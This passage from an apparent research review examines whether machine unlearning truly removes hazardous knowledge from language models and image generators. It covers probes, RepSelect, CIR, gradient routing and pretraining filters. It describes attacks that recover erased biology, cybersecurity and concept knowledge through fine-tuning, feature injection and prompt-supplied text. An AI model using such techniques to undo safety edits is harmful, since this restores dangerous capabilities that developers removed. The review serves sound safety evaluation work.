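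The last layer holds one weight vector per class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the activation. Unlearning had mostly turned the forgotten class's vector away from the activations for that class's images, but those activations still formed a cluster. Most methods worked about as well when Gao and colleagues restricted them to the last layer, which leaves all earlier activations unchanged.

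However, a successful probe doesn't prove that unlearning failed. On a CIFAR-10 network retrained without the class, the probe still scored 77%. On CIFAR-100, it scored 85% on a class the network had never seen, compared with 75% on the original network. A network can learn about wings and sky from birds, and these features also separate aeroplanes from other pictures. The probe then learns the label from its training data. Of the six methods, the one that scored 75% on CIFAR-10 is below the 77% baseline and so shows no sign of hidden knowledge on this measure, while the two that scored more than 92% do.

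Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy: fixing each class's weight vector to the average activation of its images, so that training can't just turn the vector away from it. One version lowered probe accuracy to 31% and kept 92% accuracy on the other classes. They consider this better than retraining, but it removes too much if the aim is to match a network that never saw the class.

### When the measures disagree

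Retrained networks also differ from one another, so in *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten of them for comparison. They also fine-tuned each network on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes it needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for retraining and four unlearning methods. All the networks had about zero accuracy on the forgotten class before fine-tuning.

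| Network | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| SSD | 70% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D look like cases of hidden knowledge on both measures, since they relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks and lost less accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB passed the probe test but relearned fastest. Its accuracy on the other classes was zero by then, so it was probably giving every picture the same label. With Amnesiac, the probe could read the class, but fine-tuning did not restore it within the time allowed.

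The retrained networks scored 45% here and 77% in the study by Gao and colleagues, although both studies used the same dataset and type of network. The two teams trained their probes differently, so a probe score means little unless it is compared with the score of a retrained network probed in the same way.

Yong and colleagues also compared activations. On the forgotten class, the retrained networks had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, while SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52. In their view, a network outside the range of the ten retrained ones has not matched retraining, but a network inside it may still hold the knowledge. A mismatch does not prove that knowledge is hidden, either. If the last layer computes *Wh* from the activation *h*, an edit can add the same vector *z*, with *Wz* = 0, to every activation. The activations then no longer match retraining, even though the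 outputs are unchanged and *z* contains nothing about the class.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of hidden knowledge in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made a classifier forget particular images, mostly unusual-looking aeroplanes, instead of a whole class. A network retrained without these images still recognised about half of them, because it had learned from other aeroplanes, and the unlearned networks did about as well. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of network on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at 50%. Since fine-tuning did not help the retrained network recognise these images, the unlearned networks' improvement must have come from knowledge they still held.

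### Missed knowledge and false alarms

A probe can find nothing even when a language model's weights still hold the answer, as the attacks on RMU showed. A linear probe can also miss traces that are encoded nonlinearly.

Damage to a model can also look like removal, so Ataee and Triantafillou check three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and general text. RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, about 10,000-fold on hazardous text and left it unchanged on general text. But perplexity also rose about 100-fold on harmless biology and computing text, which a check of general text alone would have missed.

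Attacks that are too generic cause the same kind of error. LUNAR, a method that redirects activations to produce "I don't know" responses, looked robust in its original tests but not when re-tested with attacks adapted to it.

Errors in the other direction are common with multiple-choice questions. A 2026 analysis of two Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, edited with RMU and a variant of it, looked at questions that the models got right only after an attack. The written reply contained reasoning that supported the chosen answer in only 40% to 47% of cases. The other replies were incoherent, contradicted the answer or gave no support for it. The attack only partly explains this, because the share was just 60% to 63% even on questions that the edited models had answered correctly all along.

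The same analysis shows how restoring a model's general ability can look like recovering hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the WMDP-Bio score of a model unlearned with gradient difference from 26% to 54%. Its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the model had regained its ability to answer questions in general. For the RMU model, WMDP-Bio rose from 28% to 70% while MMLU fell slightly, which is much better evidence that the biology knowledge had survived unlearning.

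*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* proposes that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and match the way people will use the model. Running the test on a retrained model is the most direct way to check the first point. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) counts forgotten questions that a model gets wrong at first but right in every variant. In one comparison, unlearned versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, recovered 13% of the questions and a retrained model recovered 26%, so the 13% is not by itself a sign of hidden knowledge. In two other comparisons the unlearned models were six points ahead of the retrained one, so the evidence for hidden knowledge is weak. The paper also found that changing the order of the options lowered the original LLaVA's accuracy from 99% to 88%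 in one test and left the retrained model's unchanged, so part of what the original had memorised was probably the position of the right answer.

### Erased concepts in image generators

Text-to-image diffusion models gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits a prompt. Developers try to erase nudity, artists' styles and copyrighted characters from them. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between avoidance, where the edited model steers away from a concept it can still draw, and destruction, where it can no longer draw it.

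Fine-tuning can help distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, report that erased concepts can return when users fine-tune an image generator for other purposes, such as drawing a particular subject or style. If the pictures used for fine-tuning don't show the erased concept, most of the ability to draw it must have survived the edit. They propose judging erasure by whether it persists through such fine-tuning, as well as by how well it suppresses the concept and preserves other images.

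In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues tried to bring erased concepts back without changing any weights. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. They gave the original and edited generators pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog". They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to find features that responded less to the concept in the edited generator. They added these features back while the edited generator generated new scenes.

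Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 were suitable for testing. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector's detection rate was at least 20 points higher than when they added random features. They recovered the concept in 40 of the 67 cases: 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

The total of 40 recovered concepts is probably an overestimate. Shi and colleagues chose layers in two ways, which recovered 22 and 37 concepts, and they counted any concept that either one recovered. They had also looked at results on the test scenes while developing the method. In a new test with settings fixed in advance, a cat erased with a method called UCE came back in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with none for random features. The exploratory rate had been 76%. On a newer generator, FLUX, a dog breed came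 back in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

The detector also counted some pictures showing only cat fur as cats. Human rating of one sample was more encouraging. Raters saw a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

The harder problem is that the added features came from the original generator and could make the concept appear even when the prompt didn't mention it. So the experiment shows that an edited generator can sometimes still turn a signal for "cat" into a picture of a cat, but not that it can still produce the signal. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much information about the concepts survived.

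### Building a convincing test

A convincing test applies the same attack to three models: the unlearned model, the original, and one that never had the knowledge. Suppose that after fine-tuning they score 60%, 75% and 31%, respectively, on questions about the colours of lighthouses left out of the fine-tuning data. The unlearned model has kept (60 − 31)/(75 − 31), or about 66%, of the accuracy that depends on knowing the colours. If it had scored 33%, its difference from the third model would be within the sampling error.

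The facts used in the attack must not help the model guess the facts in the test, and the attack should suit the unlearning method. The tester should also try the attack on a fourth model that is known to hide the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with their frozen layers. If the attack recovers nothing from that model, its failure on the unlearned model is uninformative. Testers need to read some of the model's written answers and test it on neighbouring subjects, to avoid mistaking a broken model for one that has forgotten.

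The hardest part of testing whether hazardous knowledge has been removed is obtaining a comparison model that never had it. Such a model is easy to obtain for invented facts, but these may be too easy to remove. Models pretrained with and without a real subject, like the ones O'Brien and colleagues built for biology, would avoid this problem but require much more computation. Even with such models, a failed attack is evidence only about attacks of that kind, so a developer who reports that knowledge is gone should list the attacks that failed and how much data and computation they used.

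## Why is erasure undone, and do more selective edits last?

Fine-tuning a network on some erased facts can bring back other erased facts that are independent of them, so something inside the network must connect the two groups. Researchers disagree about what this connection is, and most have based an unlearning method on their own explanation. How long each method's erasure lasts is therefore evidence about why erasure fails.

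### Directions that many facts share

Suppose a layer computes the correct colour's score as *w·a*, where *w* is a list of weights and *a* is the activation. A question about the lighthouse at Port Ansel gives the activation (10, 1), and one about the lighthouse at Port Corran gives (10, 0). The first number is large for any question about a lighthouse's colour, while the second is nonzero only for Port Ansel.

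Gradient ascent changes the weights in proportion to the activation. To lower Port Ansel's score by 10, it changes them by about (−0.99, −0.10), which also lowers Port Corran's score by 9.9. Fine-tuning on Port Corran's colour then restores the first weight, which recovers 99% of what Port Ansel's score lost. A more selective edit would lower only the second weight, by 10. Port Corran's activation there is zero, so the edit would not change its score, and fine-tuning on it would not change the second weight.

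*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports this kind of overlap in a small Llama model. The paper compares the weight change that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" with the changes that would unlearn other facts. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and about 0.1 for facts such as water containing hydrogen. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's concept of a capital, which also makes "Madrid" less likely.

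For a single token, the weight change is the product of two vectors: the activation *a* entering a module and the gradient *g* at its output. The similarity between two such changes is

cos(*a*₁, *a*₂) · cos(*g*₁, *g*₂),

so removing what two facts share from either vector reduces the overlap.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions are shared, but principal component analysis offers a way to guess. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Strong components tend to represent things that many texts have in common.

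Sondej and colleagues found the principal components of the activations that hazardous biology text produces in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They analysed roughly 400 components and measured what share of each method's weight change within them fell in the 50 strongest. The share was 33% to 41% for ordinary unlearning methods, 34% for fine-tuning on the hazardous text, and about 6% for their own method, RepSelect. An even spread would give 12.5%.

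Their figures don't really support their description of the weaker directions as specific to the forget set. The ten strongest components hold 19.3% of the variance in forget-set activations and 4.5% of the variance in ordinary biology text, a ratio of 4.3. For the weaker components 300 to 400, the ratio is only 1.4, so the strong directions distinguish hazardous text from harmless text better. Editing the weak directions does less damage because harmless text varies little along them. Each holds about a twelfth as much of the harmless text's variance as one of the top ten does.

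### How RepSelect works

RepSelect edits only the MLP modules, the part of each layer that transforms a position's vector after attention has mixed in information from other positions. It has five steps:

1. Train a temporary low-rank adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model readily produces the unwanted material. A model that rarely writes abuse has few abusive activations to edit.
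2. With the adapter on, go through the forget set once and add up the gradient that would make the material less likely. Leave the weights unchanged for now.
3. Discard the adapter and split the summed gradient *G* of each weight matrix into components, *G* = Σ λᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ. Here *v*ᵢ is an input direction, *u*ᵢ an output direction and λᵢ the component's strength.
4. Damp the 512 strongest components by dividing each by λᵢ/λ_min on the input side and again on the output side, where λ_min is the weakest strength among the 512.
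5. Apply the damped gradient to the weights in a single update, scaled to stay within a limit on damage.

After step 4, a component with original strength λᵢ has strength λ_min²/λᵢ. For example, strengths of 10, 2 and 1 become 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the component that would have dominated the update now contributes least.

A proposition in the paper estimates how much of an attack can interfere with such an edit. If an edit avoids the top *k* components entirely, and fine-tuning changes the weights in proportion to *G*, then the share of the squared size of the fine-tuning change that falls in the edited directions is

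Σ_{i>k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

If the components have strengths of 10 and 1 and the edit avoids the first, the share is 1/101, or about 1%. But an attacker's data may not produce a gradient like *G*, and RepSelect only damps the strong components instead of avoiding them completely.

Sondej and colleagues got their main results with the version above, but they now recommend a variant that takes the components from the retain set and damps them more strongly. This seems closer to the original idea, since the retain set shows directly which directions harmless text uses.

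### Biology stays low, abuse comes back

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five baselines, including NPO and RMU, on three models and five datasets. They stopped each method once the edited model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a fixed amount. Each method got 30 tuning runs to find the settings whose erasure best survived fine-tuning, which is unusually fair to the baselines. They then attacked each edited model with ten passes of fine-tuning on examples left out of the test. The score is the highest average probability per token that the model gave the unwanted answer during the attack.

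In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did. These ratios are large partly because the baselines lowered it so little. The table gives the actual probabilities for hazardous biology on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous biology facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
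| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit compression | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

After the strongest attack, RepSelect's probability was 13 points below the original model's, and NPO's was 2 points below. The tight limit on damage doesn't explain the gap. With a limit 30 times looser, RepSelect's probability fell to 0.5%, while every baseline's stayed above 11%. But RepSelect's MMLU score dropped from 71% to 49% at the looser limit. At the standard limit, MMLU hardly changed.

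The experiment doesn't include a model that never learned the biology. Such a model would still guess some words of the answer, perhaps more than 2% of the time. If so, RepSelect may have taught the model to avoid the answer, which requires some knowledge of it. The results for free-text answers are less extreme. After the attack, the RepSelect model's answers contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 28.3% for the original model.

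The results for tendencies are much weaker. On text about abusing animals, RepSelect lowered Llama's probability from 15.6% to 12.8%, but the baselines matched this before any attack, with NPO reaching 12.4% and RMU 13.5%. Fine-tuning then reversed the baselines' gains almost completely, in some cases within one pass. It also raised the RepSelect model's probability to 17.8%, above the original model's 15.6%.

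RepSelect still did better than no unlearning, because the same attack also makes the original model more abusive. Sondej and colleagues put the reduction on this dataset at 13% per token, which they note compounds over a 50-token answer to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1% of the original probability. That figure applies to one exact answer, and a model can write something abusive in many other ways, so it does not mean that abuse becomes a thousand times rarer.

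On all three models, RepSelect again reduced sycophancy at least four times as much as the best baseline did. Sondej and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart, without exact values, and they tested the sycophancy reduction only against fine-tuning.

They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of how RepSelect works. The first damps the strong components of the fine-tuning gradient, so that fine-tuning concentrates on the directions RepSelect edited. This raised Llama's probability of abusive text only to 13.8%, less than plain fine-tuning did. But the attack may be weak, because it raised the probability for NPO only from 12.4% to 13.3%, and plain fine-tuning undoes NPO easily. The second attack removes the strong components completely. It raised the biology probability to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for plain fine-tuning.

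### An earlier method and an outside test

RepSelect grew out of Sondej and Yang's CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which projects out the strongest components completely instead of damping them as RepSelect does. CIR also uses a different forget loss, MLP breaking, which trains each MLP's output to have no component along its original output.

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang noticed that whatever the model forgot before its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1% survived fine-tuning, while whatever it forgot afterwards usually came back. This fits the lighthouse example, where damage to Port Corran is a sign that the edit has changed a shared weight. However, they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models.

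They also warned that CIR might not work for tendencies. A fact about one virus is rare in ordinary text, but the representations behind deception or power-seeking may be common, and CIR would then protect them from the edit. RepSelect's poor result on abuse suggests that this problem remains, though its adapter helps. Without the adapter, it lost 14% to 66% of its gains on the two tendencies and on facts about real people.

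In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a paper from a different research group, re-ran CIR. It also introduced minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the strongest components from the activations before computing the forget loss. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on hazardous questions before and after 100 passes of fine-tuning on other questions.

| Method | Biology, before | Biology, after | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after |
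|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

This is good outside evidence for CIR, which accounts for most of the improvement. MCU adds a few points on top of CIR and very little without it. CIR's effect also depends on the forget loss. Combined with RMU, CIR left biology accuracy at 47.6% after the attack.

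A control experiment for MCU compared removing the strongest components with removing the same number of middling components or random directions. On cybersecurity, accuracy after the attack was 31.6% with the strongest components removed, 36.9% with the middling ones and 37.6% with random directions. Removing random directions made no difference compared with CIR alone, so MCU's benefit comes from avoiding the strong components in particular.

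### How long would an attacker need?

The MCU paper also measures how quickly fine-tuning undoes a change along each component. For a component with variance σ² and *T* steps of fine-tuning, its theory predicts that the share undone is about

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where *c* is a constant. Suppose ten steps undo 95% of a change along a strong component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps undo only 3%. The measurements follow this pattern, with strong components often recovering by more than 90% and weak ones by much less.

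If the formula held indefinitely, a thousand steps would also undo the change to the weak component. The paper argues that this would not happen, because different texts push a weak component in unrelated directions and their effects average out. That argument should hold when the attacker trains on facts other than the erased ones, but not when the training text contains the erased facts.

Neither CIR nor RepSelect has been tested against a well-resourced attacker. Sondej and colleagues attacked RepSelect by fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples for ten passes, at a learning rate chosen so that recovery levelled off by then. The 100 passes used against CIR also covered small sets of questions. The largest model RepSelect was tested on has 15.7 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. The paper reports no replication by another group. Sondej and Yang estimate that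 making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts than they did. The weak directions might then start to overlap.

### Flatter loss surfaces

In 2025 Fan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, based on sharpness-aware minimisation. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance, so they train the model to keep forgetting even after a small push toward relearning. At each step, the method looks for the push δ that most undoes the forgetting, and lowers the loss there:

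min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of *L*_forget(θ + δ).

Here θ denotes the weights and ρ the largest perturbation allowed. If training succeeds, the forget loss is flat around the final weights.

The evidence for this method is mixed. When the MCU researchers added it to MLP breaking and CIR, cybersecurity accuracy after the attack fell from 37.2% to 28.5%, a better result than MCU's. On biology, accuracy rose slightly, from 29.7% to 31.4%. Sondej and colleagues combined it with NPO and got a probability of 15.6% on hazardous biology after fine-tuning, slightly worse than NPO alone. However, they used settings tuned for plain NPO, so the comparison may understate how well the combination works.

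Flatness and weak components are closely related. The MCU paper shows that, in a simplified model, fine-tuning is slow to undo changes in directions where the attacker's loss curves gently. Activations and gradients both tend to be small in these directions. CIR restricts the edit to them, while sharpness-aware training looks for weights where the edit survives changes in any direction. This may be why combining the two sometimes helps.

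### Neurons that hide a fact

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses individual neurons to explain why erasure is undone. For a neuron with activation *h* and a correct answer with probability *P*, the paper computes *h* · ∂*P*/∂*h*, which is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Unlearning can lower the answer's probability by weakening neurons with positive values or by strengthening neurons with negative ones. The paper calls the strengthened neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" because they hide the fact without removing it.

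Yang and colleagues made 3-billion-parameter models unlearn facts about celebrities. With most methods, opposition to the answer grew more than support for it shrank. The best evidence that a fact was hidden rather than erased came from comparing the right answer with a random wrong one in the middle layers. If the fact were gone, the right answer would score higher about half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, it scored higher only about 20% of the time in some layers, so those layers must still have held information about the fact.

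Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever opposition to the answer grows. With this penalty, the middle layers were close to 50%. On TOFU, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on the rest. Overlap with the right answers was 45% after gradient difference and 32% after SSIUU. Randomly mismatched answers score about 20%, so SSIUU reduced recovery but did not prevent it.

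The celebrity results are harder to interpret. After the same attack, Llama answered 48% of the test questions correctly with gradient difference and 15% with SSIUU. But each question had three options, and the test included only questions the unlearned model had got wrong. If fine-tuning randomly changed the answers of a model that had lost the facts, its score would still rise from zero toward 33%. Gradient difference's 48% is therefore a sign of recovery, but SSIUU's 15% may mean only that the model's answers barely changed.

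Yang and colleagues found the opposing neurons mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens a position uses. CIR and RepSelect don't change the attention weights, so they can't train new opposing neurons there. Part of their durability might come from this restriction rather than from their choice of directions.

One of Sondej and colleagues' experiments suggests that the choice of directions still affects how much is erased and how much returns. They restricted the update to one band of components at a time and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Edits in weaker bands generally erased more, and less of it came back. On abusive text with Qwen3.5-9B, edits in the stronger bands erased more at first, but fine-tuning undid more of the erasure.

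### Sentence form

Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the return of forgotten information to sentence form, because unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrases in TOFU's answers. They tracked the model's loss separately on each answer's template ("The full name of the author is...") and on the name itself, and the template's loss grew faster during unlearning. Fine-tuning on other authors' names then restored the template, and the forgotten name returned with it.

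The gradients fit this account. In the unlearned model, fine-tuning on questions of the same form pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten answers would have. Fine-tuning on questions about the same topic but in a different form pushed them in a much less similar direction.

With the varied forget questions that prevented this recovery, the losses on the template and the name stayed about equal. The model also needed fewer unlearning steps, which reduced the damage to its knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember. Its answers about them had an overlap of 0.41 with the right answers, compared with 0.10 after unlearning from uniform questions. This method needs only better data, while the other methods in this section use more complicated training to make erasure last.

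Sondej and Yang's comparison of capitals also suggests that wording matters. The weight change for forgetting France's capital in English had a similarity of 0.84 to the change for Spain's capital in English, but only 0.16 to the change for France's capital in Russian. Sharing the same wording therefore produced more overlap than sharing the same fact. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the similarity was 0.48 for the Spanish version and 0.04 for the Portuguese version, which look very much alike.

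### Telling the explanations apart

Some of these accounts may describe the same process. If every forget-set text follows the same template, that template will probably produce strong components, so a method that avoids strong components will also avoid the template. Opposing neurons could be how a network suppresses the template. On hazardous biology, the strongest components correspond both to very common words such as "the" and to topic words such as "virus", so they seem to mix form with subject.

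But the accounts make different predictions about rewording. If form is the main cause, varied wording should make ordinary unlearning last longer. Sondej and colleagues gave every method three wordings of each hazardous fact, and the erased knowledge still came back under the baseline methods. This is only weak evidence against the syntax account for knowledge from pretraining, because three short statements are far less varied than Yoon and colleagues' reworded questions. Most of the evidence for the syntax account comes from TOFU's invented authors rather than from real facts.

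Findings also differ on where durable edits make their changes. RepSelect's weight changes mostly avoid the strong components, but the MCU paper found that CIR, which lasts well, still changed the activations most along strong components. Both findings can be true, because a weight that takes input from a weak direction can produce output along a strong one, and later layers can amplify the result. The strength of the components an edit changes therefore does not by itself predict whether the edit will last, and it matters whether one measures the change in the weights or in the activations.

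Researchers could settle much of this by varying wording and filtering separately. They would unlearn the same pretrained facts from uniform or varied wordings, with or without damping the strong components, and edit the same modules each time. They would match the four resulting models on forgetting and damage, then fine-tune each on text that shares either the form or the topic of the erased facts. If varied wording alone made the edit last, the syntax account would be right. If damping still helped with varied wording, the models must share more than sentence form.

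A second experiment could test the directions without any fine-tuning. In one copy of an ordinary unlearned model, researchers would reverse only the part of the weight change that lies along the strong components. In another copy, they would reverse only the rest. If the shared-direction account is right, the first reversal should bring back most of the facts. If neither reversal does, but switching off the opposing neurons does, hiding would be the better explanation.

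## Does removal last longer when it is built into training?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether erasure lasts if the edited model gives the same answers as a model that never saw the forget set. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until their outputs were almost identical. As a control, they trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs.

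All three models now behaved alike. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The result was the same for arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

The two copies differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model's old weights must have kept something that its outputs no longer showed. Training a finished model toward the right outputs therefore doesn't guarantee removal, even if the outputs are perfect. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the unwanted text out of training, by confining what the network learns from that text to weights that can later be deleted, or by training a fresh network to copy one that has already been through unlearning.

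### Leaving the text out

O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology-filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. To decide what to leave out, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. They flagged as suspect any training document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data.

The strictest filter dropped every suspect document. A milder version, used only for the last stage of training, ran a small classifier on the suspect documents and kept those classified as harmless. The classifier reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Because it ran only on suspect documents, it added less than 1% to the training computation.

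The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On hazardous biology, they scored at chance when the researchers compared the probability of each answer's full text, a method that prevents a model from guessing by comparing the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps at most, but the filtered models resisted substantially throughout. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring back any biology knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breakers, an edit that rotates activations on harmful text to be at right angles to their original direction.

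Ten thousand steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more. They expect finding suitable training text to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

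### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models could use knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models could still answer the questions when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this. Circuit breakers disrupt the processing of hazardous text, including text in the prompt, so the model failed to give answers that the prompt contained. The combination also resisted worked examples and learned disturbances of the activations better than filtering alone. Those disturbances had raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on full answers, so they may have given the models test-taking shortcuts rather than knowledge of biology.

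One attack, fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract in the prompt, defeated every model, including those with both safeguards. This probably works because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breakers, and the abstract then provides the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

How much this weakness matters depends on how easy the text is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right paper can also read it without a model. A model might still help them understand it, though. The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect a filtered model to a database of hazardous papers only for vetted users.

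### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Keeping such pages is risky, because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology represented the useful knowledge closely related to it.

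The study tested two versions of token filtering. With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads the original. For the same drop in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford calculated how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of the usual computation to match a model trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match one trained with token removal.

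Those ratios measure how much knowledge was missing before an attack, and the differences in durability were much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for filtering, more than tenfold over circuit breakers. The difference may be because they deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against false alarms.

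Rathi and Radford found that token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the removed topic. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suspect that the token-filtered model learns to refuse whenever it meets tokens it never learned to predict, which are easy to recognise. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to teach one to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infection.

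### Weights set aside for deletion

In 2024 Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a later version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserves a small part of every layer for the forget topic. In one experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then depends on how the text is labelled:

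- On text about the forget topic, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as harmless, SGTM switches the reserved weights off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- On text without a confident label, all the weights learn as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose the score for "green" is *r* + *s*, where *r* comes from the general weights and *s* from the reserved ones, and the score must reach 4 for the model to name the lighthouse's colour. Ordinary training might raise each number to 2, so deleting *s* would leave half the score. Under SGTM, a labelled sentence about the lighthouse can change only *s*, so *s* rises to 4 and deleting it reduces the score to 0. If an unlabelled travel blog then repeats the fact before the deletion, *r* hardly changes, because the score is already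 4 and little error is left to correct.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is the main advantage over filtering, which gives no protection against text it misses. Shilov and colleagues measured it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget topic. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

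For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They labelled whole articles, so any biology in an article classified as medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When performance on other subjects was equal, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. They then measured how many biology tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

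| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

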